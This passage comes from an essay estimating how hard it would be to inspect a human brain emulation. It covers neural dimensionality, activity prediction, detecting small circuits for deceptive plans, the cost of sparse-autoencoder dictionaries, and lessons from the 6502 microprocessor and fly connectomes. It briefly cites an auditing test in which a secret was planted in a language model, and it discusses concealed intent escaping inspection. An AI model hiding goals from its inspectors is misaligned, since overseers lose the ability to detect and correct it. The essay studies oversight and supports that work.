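Manley and colleagues (2024) made the largest recording so far, imaging up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, several cameras filmed the mice as they ran on a treadmill, groomed and moved as they liked. About half the variance in neural activity lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. But the number of dimensions kept rising with the number of neurons, into the thousands, with no sign of a limit. More than 90% of the dimensions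 had no detectable connection to the animals' movements or to what they sensed. The unconnected patterns spread across the whole cortex and lasted from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, suggests that they might reflect internal states such as hunger, but says that nobody knows what they do.

### Why the counts disagree

Other large recordings appear to contradict this result. Wang and colleagues imaged the brains of six larval zebrafish, most of them hunting, at about 2,000 points per fish, each probably covering several neurons. The participation ratio levelled off as they included more points, and a random sample of points had nearly the same distribution of strong and weak patterns as the whole brain.

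Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, about 320 at a time. If all neurons vary equally, their formula for the participation ratio of N neurons simplifies to

D = N / (1 + (N − 1) × q)

where q is the average squared correlation between pairs of neurons. Suppose a typical correlation is 0.1, so q is 0.01. Ten neurons then have 9 dimensions, a hundred have 50, a thousand have 91, and a million have 100. The early part of this curve is nearly a straight line, which may be why the small recordings of 2016 showed steady growth. With the correlations in the real data, the curve levelled off by a few thousand neurons, at a value that was still in the hundreds. The team checked the method on a separate recording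 of the frontal cortex, where predictions from 275 neurons agreed well with measurements from as many as 10,000.

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count, so both results can be correct. A thousand very weak patterns barely change the participation ratio. Manley's team counted such patterns using shared variance component analysis, which splits the neurons into two groups, looks for patterns that rise and fall together in both, and keeps those that also do so in a separate part of the recording. This excludes noise that affects one neuron at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, Manley's team also found that counts based on principal components often level off. Dahmen and colleagues warn that their own result may not hold for methods that count weak patterns fully.

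It is still unclear what the weak patterns are. Averaging over more neurons suppresses noise, so a larger recording can reveal weaker patterns that were already there. Slight movements of the brain under the microscope could also affect both groups of neurons, producing patterns that pass the test. "Unrelated to behaviour" means unrelated to what the cameras filmed, and the footage might not show a tensed muscle or a change in heart rate.

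Weak patterns can still carry useful information. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, five mice looked at striped images whose tilt differed by at most four degrees, while a microscope recorded 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse. The information about these differences kept growing as the researchers included more neurons. A few hundred neurons may be enough to tell that an animal is looking at stripes, but not to make the finest distinctions its brain can make.

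None of these experiments gives a dimensionality for a human brain. The values that level off come mostly from single regions or very small brains, and distant regions may do quite different things. If every patch of 100,000 neurons in a human brain had 300 dimensions and all the patches were independent, the total would be about 260 million. Real patches are not independent, so the true figure should be lower, but the existing recordings don't show by how much. Dimensionality also changes with the brain's state, and in the mice it often differed by half or more between states.

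An emulation would have no measurement noise to use as a cutoff for weak patterns, so an inspector would have to decide which ones were too weak to matter.

### Predicting activity instead of recording it

If a program can predict neural activity, an inspector may not need to store or read all of it. In 2025, researchers working with the MICrONS recordings published a model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on the responses of many neurons in several mice to natural videos. The model could also predict responses to new kinds of images, such as moving dots, and needed little extra training for a new mouse. This suggests that much of these neurons' activity follows from the video, the animal's behaviour and rules shared across mice.

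ZAPBench, a benchmark released the same year, tests how well programs predict activity across nearly an entire brain. It uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. Each program takes a short stretch of activity as input and predicts up to the next half minute. The errors grow as the programs predict further ahead.

How much such models compress the activity depends on whether the inspector needs an exact record. If an approximate one is enough, the inspector can keep the video and the model and throw the rest away. An exact record must also include the model's errors. For values that follow a bell curve, a model that predicts a fraction R² of the variance saves

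½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²)) bits per value.

A model that predicts half the variance in a recording saves half a bit per value, and one that predicts 90% saves 1.7 bits. If each value takes 16 bits, even the second model shrinks the recording by only about a tenth.

A model can also predict activity without explaining it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters, so two models may predict the same activity through different internal mechanisms. They want tests to also include behaviour and responses to deliberate disturbances. For an inspector, the prediction errors may be the most useful result. If a model trained on a person's ordinary activity suddenly predicts badly, something unusual may be happening.

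### Rare and small circuits

The main objection to all these shortcuts is that they preserve the broad pattern of activity, while an inspector may be looking for something small or rare. Suppose a circuit of 10,000 neurons becomes active only when an emulated person is planning to deceive someone. A random sample of a million neurons would contain an average of 0.12 neurons from that circuit and would have an 89% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of containing at least one, the sample would need about 26 million neurons.

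Random mixtures include every neuron, but the circuit's contribution is tiny. About 860 million neurons fire in any 10 milliseconds. The squared distance between two such moments with unrelated activity is about 1.7 billion, so the permitted error of 10% is about 170 million. Switching the whole circuit on changes the squared distance by about 10,000, which is 17,000 times smaller than the error. The circuit would be easy to see by comparing two runs that started from the same snapshot and differed only in whether it was on. But the difference would soon spread to other neurons, and the inspector would first need to know what to change.

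This problem occurred in the zebrafish experiments. When Wang and colleagues removed hunting from their recordings, random samples still resembled the whole brain, if anything more closely than before. Yet one cluster of neurons that had been active together during the hunts no longer grouped together. The overall statistics alone would have given little reason to suspect that hunting had taken place.

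One reply is that an inspector can start with a coarse search and then read selected neurons in full. All the spikes of a 10,000-neuron circuit amount to only 80 kilobytes per second. Operators could use the mixtures and the prediction errors to identify unusual moments, then rerun those moments from a snapshot and examine one region at a time.

This works only if the circuit leaves some trace in the coarse search. There is some evidence that small groups of neurons affect their surroundings. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, used light to stimulate 1 to 16 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while imaging hundreds of their neighbours. They report that a few spikes in a single neuron can recruit thousands of others. Larger groups had less effect per neuron, but it was easier to tell from the surrounding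 activity which group had been stimulated. However, the researchers knew which neurons they had stimulated and when, and they looked close by, whereas an inspector would have to search a whole brain for an unknown circuit without knowing when it was active.

Inspectors could also start from something the person did and work backwards through the wiring. The average neuron has about 2,000 incoming synapses, so going back three steps leads to as many as 8 billion neurons. If neurons fire about once per second, however, only about 20 of those inputs will have fired in the previous 10 milliseconds. Following only the active inputs leads to at most 8,000 neurons after three steps, which is few enough to examine, but the limit rises to over a billion after seven steps. Tracing backwards therefore works best for causes that came a few tens of milliseconds before the act, but a plan to deceive someone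 may have formed days earlier.

A circuit that stays silent until something specific triggers it is harder still to examine, because even a complete record of the activity would not reveal what it does. The inspector would have to find the circuit in the wiring diagram or run copies of the emulation through many situations to try to trigger it.

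## Projected cost of analysing a whole emulated brain

Google DeepMind (2025) used 110 PB of disk space for Gemma Scope 2, which it believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The same space would hold 44 hours of one emulated brain's spike list, or about 40 copies of the 2.7 PB that the detailed brain model keeps in memory (20 if its synapses can learn). Saving the state of every synapse at every time step would fill the disks after 4 milliseconds.

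The largest model that Gemma Scope 2 covered has 27 billion parameters. Nobody has trained a dictionary on anything close to a whole human brain or tested how the costs grow with brain size, so any estimate has to extrapolate far beyond the figures from language models. The size of that extrapolation depends mostly on how much of the brain the inspector wants to cover.

These calculations treat 10 milliseconds of brain activity as one sample, in place of a token. They use 40 billion samples, the same as the number of tokens Gao and colleagues used to train OpenAI's largest autoencoder. That many samples cover 12.7 years of the emulated person's life. Just running the emulation for that long would cost about $8.9 billion, and its spike list would fill 275 EB. Training takes six operations per parameter per sample, and each parameter takes two bytes. An H100 costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion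 useful operations per second on large matrices, about 40% of its peak.

### One dictionary for the whole brain

An exhaustive analysis would train one sparse autoencoder on all 86 billion neurons together, so that it could find a pattern however widely the pattern was spread. If the dictionary has as many entries as there are neurons, its two grids contain

2 × (86 × 10^9)² = 1.5 × 10^22 parameters.

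They would take up 30 ZB, nearly twice the world's digital storage in 2025. Training would take 3.5 × 10^33 operations, about 370 million times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Those chips would need about 140,000 years to complete the training.

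Even this estimate is probably low, because it assumes a dictionary with only one entry per neuron. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have nearly 200 entries for each number in the list they explain. Larger dictionaries also need more samples. By OpenAI's scaling rule, even the dictionary assumed here would need about 270 times as many samples as the 16-million-entry autoencoder did, or 3,400 years of brain activity. Many copies of the emulation could generate this data in parallel, but if they learned, they would gradually become different brains.

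The dictionary would still miss any memory that the person never recalled during the recording, because it describes spikes and such a memory would exist only in the synapses. It would also miss the order of events across samples, because each sample is a separate snapshot of activity.

### A dictionary for every region

A regional analysis would divide the brain into 860,000 groups of 100,000 neighbouring neurons and give each group its own dictionary of a million entries:

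860,000 × 2 × 100,000 × 1,000,000 = 1.7 × 10^17 parameters.

This plan has ten times as many dictionary entries as the exhaustive plan, but each entry describes 100,000 neurons instead of 86 billion, so it has 86,000 times fewer parameters. The dictionaries would take up 0.34 EB. Training them would cost $57 billion and occupy 2 million H100s for about 20 months.

A research laboratory could easily afford to analyse a single group. Its dictionary has 200 billion parameters, its spikes take up 320 TB, and training costs about $67,000. The groups don't depend on each other, so an inspector could start with the most interesting ones. About 80% of all the groups would be in the cerebellum, where most of the neurons are, and leaving those out would reduce the total cost to about $11 billion.

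Sparse firing might reduce the projected cost further. Only about 1% of neurons fire in any 10 milliseconds, so software that skipped the silent ones could need a hundredth of the arithmetic. But H100s do scattered arithmetic at least six times more slowly, so the saving would be at most 17-fold. If 100 milliseconds turned out to be a better sample length, though, 40 billion samples would take 127 years to collect.

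The regional plan would miss patterns that span several groups. If a person's intention involved neurons in the frontal cortex and the hippocampus, each dictionary might contain an unlinked fragment of it. Linking every pair of groups, as cross-layer transcoders link the layers of a language model, would take 3.7 × 10^22 parameters, more than the exhaustive dictionary. The wiring diagram could rule out pairs with no direct connection, but we don't know how many pairs would remain without a map of a human brain.

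### Chosen circuits and recomputed episodes

A targeted analysis would study only a small part of the brain closely. Suppose inspectors choose 1,000 circuits of 10,000 neurons and give each circuit a dictionary of 100,000 entries. They store the spikes of these circuits, along with random mixtures of the whole brain's activity, which show when the brain enters an unusual state. They also keep the last 30 daily snapshots and rerun 100 suspicious episodes over the 12.7 years.

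The dictionaries have 2 trillion parameters in total and cost less than $1 million to train. The reruns cost about $96 million because the average episode happens 12 hours after the last snapshot. The snapshots account for 150 PB of the 184 PB stored.

| | Exhaustive | Regional | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary parameters | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Storage for dictionaries | 30 ZB | 0.34 EB | 4 TB |
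| Storage for activity and snapshots | 275 EB | 275 EB | 0.18 EB |
| Training operations | 3.5 × 10^33 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Cost of computing, besides running the emulation | $5 quadrillion | $57 billion | $97 million |
| Entries to explain | 86 billion | 860 billion | 100 million |

The targeted plan needs less than twice the storage of Gemma Scope 2, but its dictionaries cover only one neuron in 8,600. The plan would miss any circuit that nobody had chosen and that barely affected the mixtures. If inspectors became suspicious of an event more than a month after it happened, they would no longer have a snapshot from which to rerun it.

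### Explaining the entries

Each dictionary entry is a pattern of neurons, and someone has to work out what it represents. At ten minutes per entry, this would take 72 million people a full working year for the regional plan and 8,300 people for the targeted plan. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, considered it infeasible for people to interpret every entry even in dictionaries with millions of entries.

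They had language models write and test the explanations instead. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published the cost of doing this for a million entries at July 2024 prices.

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanations | $160 | $3,400 |
| Testing each on five examples | $125 | $2,540 |
| An older test that predicts the entry's score on every token | $4,700 | $96,000 |

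Writing an explanation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and testing it on five examples costs about 0.6 cents, which comes to $590,000 for the targeted plan and $5.1 billion for the regional one. Five examples are few compared with the 70 per entry that EleutherAI used in one experiment. Using 70 would raise the cost of testing from about a quarter of a cent to 3.6 cents per entry.

AI has become much cheaper since then. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. At that rate, the $5.1 billion would fall 470-fold between July 2024 and December 2026, to $11 million. But the rate depends on the task, and it falls from 75-fold per year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold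 and 3.23-fold per year for two mathematics benchmarks. At 3.23-fold per year, the regional plan's explanations would still cost about $300 million. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model interprets brain activity.

Brain entries would probably take more work to explain than a language model's, because the evidence for each would be what the person was seeing, hearing and doing at the time, which takes many more tokens to describe than a text excerpt. With 30 times as many tokens, the regional total would be $150 billion at 2024 prices, or about $330 million if prices fell 470-fold.

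Some entries also cannot be understood from what activates them alone. EleutherAI found one that responded to unrelated function words and punctuation. Its purpose became clear only from its effect on the model's output, which was to make words such as "she" and "her" more likely. The equivalent test in a brain would be to rerun the emulation with the pattern switched on or off and see what changed. Running an emulation for one second costs about $22, so testing each entry for a second would cost $2.2 billion in the targeted plan and $19 trillion in the regional one. Cheaper language models would not reduce this cost, which depends on the price of running the emulation.

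The explanations may also be wrong. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert an entry's pattern directly into a language model's activations and train the model to describe it, which avoids searching through text. With their best settings, the descriptions agreed with conventional ones for 52% to 81% of entries, depending on which entries they tested. With a smaller model, agreement fell as low as 4%. Conventional descriptions are sometimes wrong too, so agreement doesn't prove that a description is correct. Neuronpedia reported in May 2026 that natural language autoencoders can sometimes label dictionary entries passably, and at lower cost than the best general models.

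It isn't clear that either method would work on a brain, because both rely on a language model to interpret patterns from its own activations or those of a similar model. Meng and colleagues connected two language models by running the same text through both and learning to translate one model's activations into the other's. An emulated person could read the same text, but a brain doesn't process it in matching tokens, and the translation might lose whatever the person thought about the text.

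If 1% of the regional plan's labels were wrong, that would be 8.6 billion errors. People could estimate the error rate by checking a few thousand labels at random, but this wouldn't tell them which of the others were wrong.

### Whether size is the real obstacle

Two problems besides the absurd cost of the exhaustive plan strengthen the case that size defeats analysis. The regional dictionaries would describe a single person and become less accurate as that person learned, whereas a company can use one set of dictionaries for every copy of its language model. Explaining each entry separately would also leave out how entries work together, and 860 billion entries form 3.7 × 10^23 pairs.

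Researchers have made narrower versions of this argument. Paulo and colleagues rule out only human labelling and propose automation instead. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude only that the field needs new algorithms. Neither group claims that analysing an emulation would be impossible.

The counterargument is that an emulation is probably decades away, and computing will be much cheaper by then. According to Roodman and Bye, AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 per year. By 2048, around when Schons guesses a first human emulation might arrive, training the regional dictionaries would cost about $5 million. The exhaustive dictionary would still cost $400 billion and not fall below $1 billion until the 2060s. These figures assume that the trend continues for decades, which it may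 not.

AI labour could grow even faster. If AI agents used a million tokens to investigate each entry in the regional plan, the total would equal a century of OpenRouter's traffic at its October 2026 rate. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenRouter's traffic grew that fast for five years, OpenRouter would then handle the same number of tokens in under three weeks. For language models, EleutherAI proposes mapping all the entries with cheap methods and investigating the most interesting with more expensive ones. The same approach could combine the regional and targeted plans for a brain.

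Size therefore seems to rule out the exhaustive plan for a long time, but probably not the regional one. A larger budget would help little, though, if complete data and well-labelled entries did not lead to understanding. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) predicted that progress in measuring brains would move the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. In 2017, Kording helped run an experiment on a system whose data was already complete.

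### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches), and used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. The simulation produced about 1.5 GB of data per second, 460 times less than a human brain's spike list, and every voltage was readable.

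Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated a transistor switching on as a spike. Because engineers know exactly how the chip works, the researchers could check whether each method gave the right answer.

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
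| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped every game, 1,565 made no difference, and some stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors seemed to respond to particular brightness levels | None of those examined was directly related to brightness |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
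| Using one area's past to predict another's activity | Some correct links between parts of the chip | Other links were wrong or missing |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Little insight into how the chip processes information |

Many of the results looked like published findings about brains, but none showed that the chip is organised to fetch an instruction, decode it, perform an operation on stored numbers, and save the result. Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data is not enough for understanding without better methods.

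Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from a microprocessor to a brain. Brains evolved, work in a highly parallel way, and have neurons with far more inputs than a transistor has. But in several respects the chip should have been easier to understand, since it is small, behaves predictably, and contains only one kind of component.

The limited range of behaviour is a better reason for doubt, since the researchers only watched three games start up. They acknowledge that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Inspectors could give an emulated person thousands of tasks designed for the purpose and follow up the results with more specific tests. The researchers also used mostly classic methods and applied them separately. The paper is good evidence that running these methods on a complete dataset does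 not automatically produce understanding, but weaker evidence that a determined investigator would fail.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. Anthropic's trial with a secret planted in a language model was one such test, and it showed that newer tools can recover at least some hidden facts. However, finding a planted bias is much easier than explaining how an entire system works.

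### What worm and fly wiring diagrams have explained

People also cite small animals as evidence that a complete map of a brain isn't enough to understand it. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, a Spanish news feature, reports growing evidence, as brain maps expand, that understanding a brain takes much more than mapping its connections.

Working out what a circuit does from its structure remains an unsolved problem, even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built from the diagram reproduce only specific behaviours. An exhaustive dictionary for the worm would have about 182,000 parameters, so the difficulty can't be due to size.

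Much of the difficulty comes from missing data. Wiring diagrams usually lack the molecular details that determine how each synapse affects the next neuron, and researchers rarely have both wiring and activity from the same animal. A working emulation would contain all of this data. The worm is therefore strong evidence that emulations are hard to build, but much weaker evidence that a finished one would be hard to analyse. The microprocessor is a closer comparison because its simulation was complete.

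Fly models have gone further. Zanichelli and colleagues say that whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. Nexithon Technologies argues that the wiring accounts for more of the fly's behaviour than most neuroscientists expected. In September 2026, researchers released a map of 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and people soon connected it to video games and robots.

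These demonstrations can give a false impression of what the wiring does. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for their source code, found that most do not complete the loop from sensing to movement, and writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said that the system was overtrained on one music track and failed on others. The system also made little use of its visual input. An inspector watching it play would therefore learn almost nothing about how a fly uses its eyes to guide its movements.

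The fly would still be a good test of the cost estimates. With one entry for each of the 139,255 neurons in Eon Systems' model, an exhaustive dictionary would have 39 billion parameters. Training it on 40 billion samples would cost about $13,000, not counting the simulation. Researchers could then compare it with dictionaries for separate regions to measure what the regional approach misses. They could also test whether the entries help predict the effects of switching neurons off. A fly model without learning would not show how well this works for a human brain, but it would let researchers replace some of the guesses with measurements.

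### Would an emulation be harder to see into than a language model?

Software can read every number in a brain emulation or a language model. One argument made in 2026 against relying on emulated people is that language models are much more visible inside, and that developers will have put far more work into designing and testing them. This is wrong if it means that language models are easier to access, but more convincing if it means that developers will have better tools for studying them and more experience with them.

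Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they have no human emulation to practise on. Language model researchers have working systems and can search the training data for the source of a behaviour, as Anthropic did when Claude answered English questions in Russian. An emulated person's equivalent of training data is a lifetime of experience, and almost none of it was recorded.

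One advantage of a brain is its familiar anatomy. An inspector interested in vision would know to start at the back of the cortex, while the 896 experts in a layer of Kimi K3 are unlabelled. But anatomy is only a rough guide. Jonas and Kording point out that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into functional areas, and that even neurons in the same visual area behave very differently.

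Sparse firing also reduces the amount of activity to examine, but this may be less of an advantage than it seems, because Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons in language models are sparse too.

An emulated person could also describe their experiences. An inspector could ask what they were thinking at thousands of moments, then look for activity that predicted the answers. This would provide labels that researchers can't get from a worm or a fly. A language model can answer questions about itself too, but Meng and colleagues describe untrained models as unreliable at identifying concepts researchers insert into their activations. People's reports are not fully reliable either, and someone hiding a plan would mislabel the activity the inspector most wanted to find.

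The claim is probably right about the first emulations, because inspectors would have had little practice on similar systems. Experience with emulated flies and mice could narrow the gap. But some of the most useful experiments on language models switch off parts of the model, insert false thoughts, or run it through the same stressful situation thousands of times. An emulated person might suffer from such experiments or refuse to take part, so inspectors might be unable to use methods that are routine for language models.
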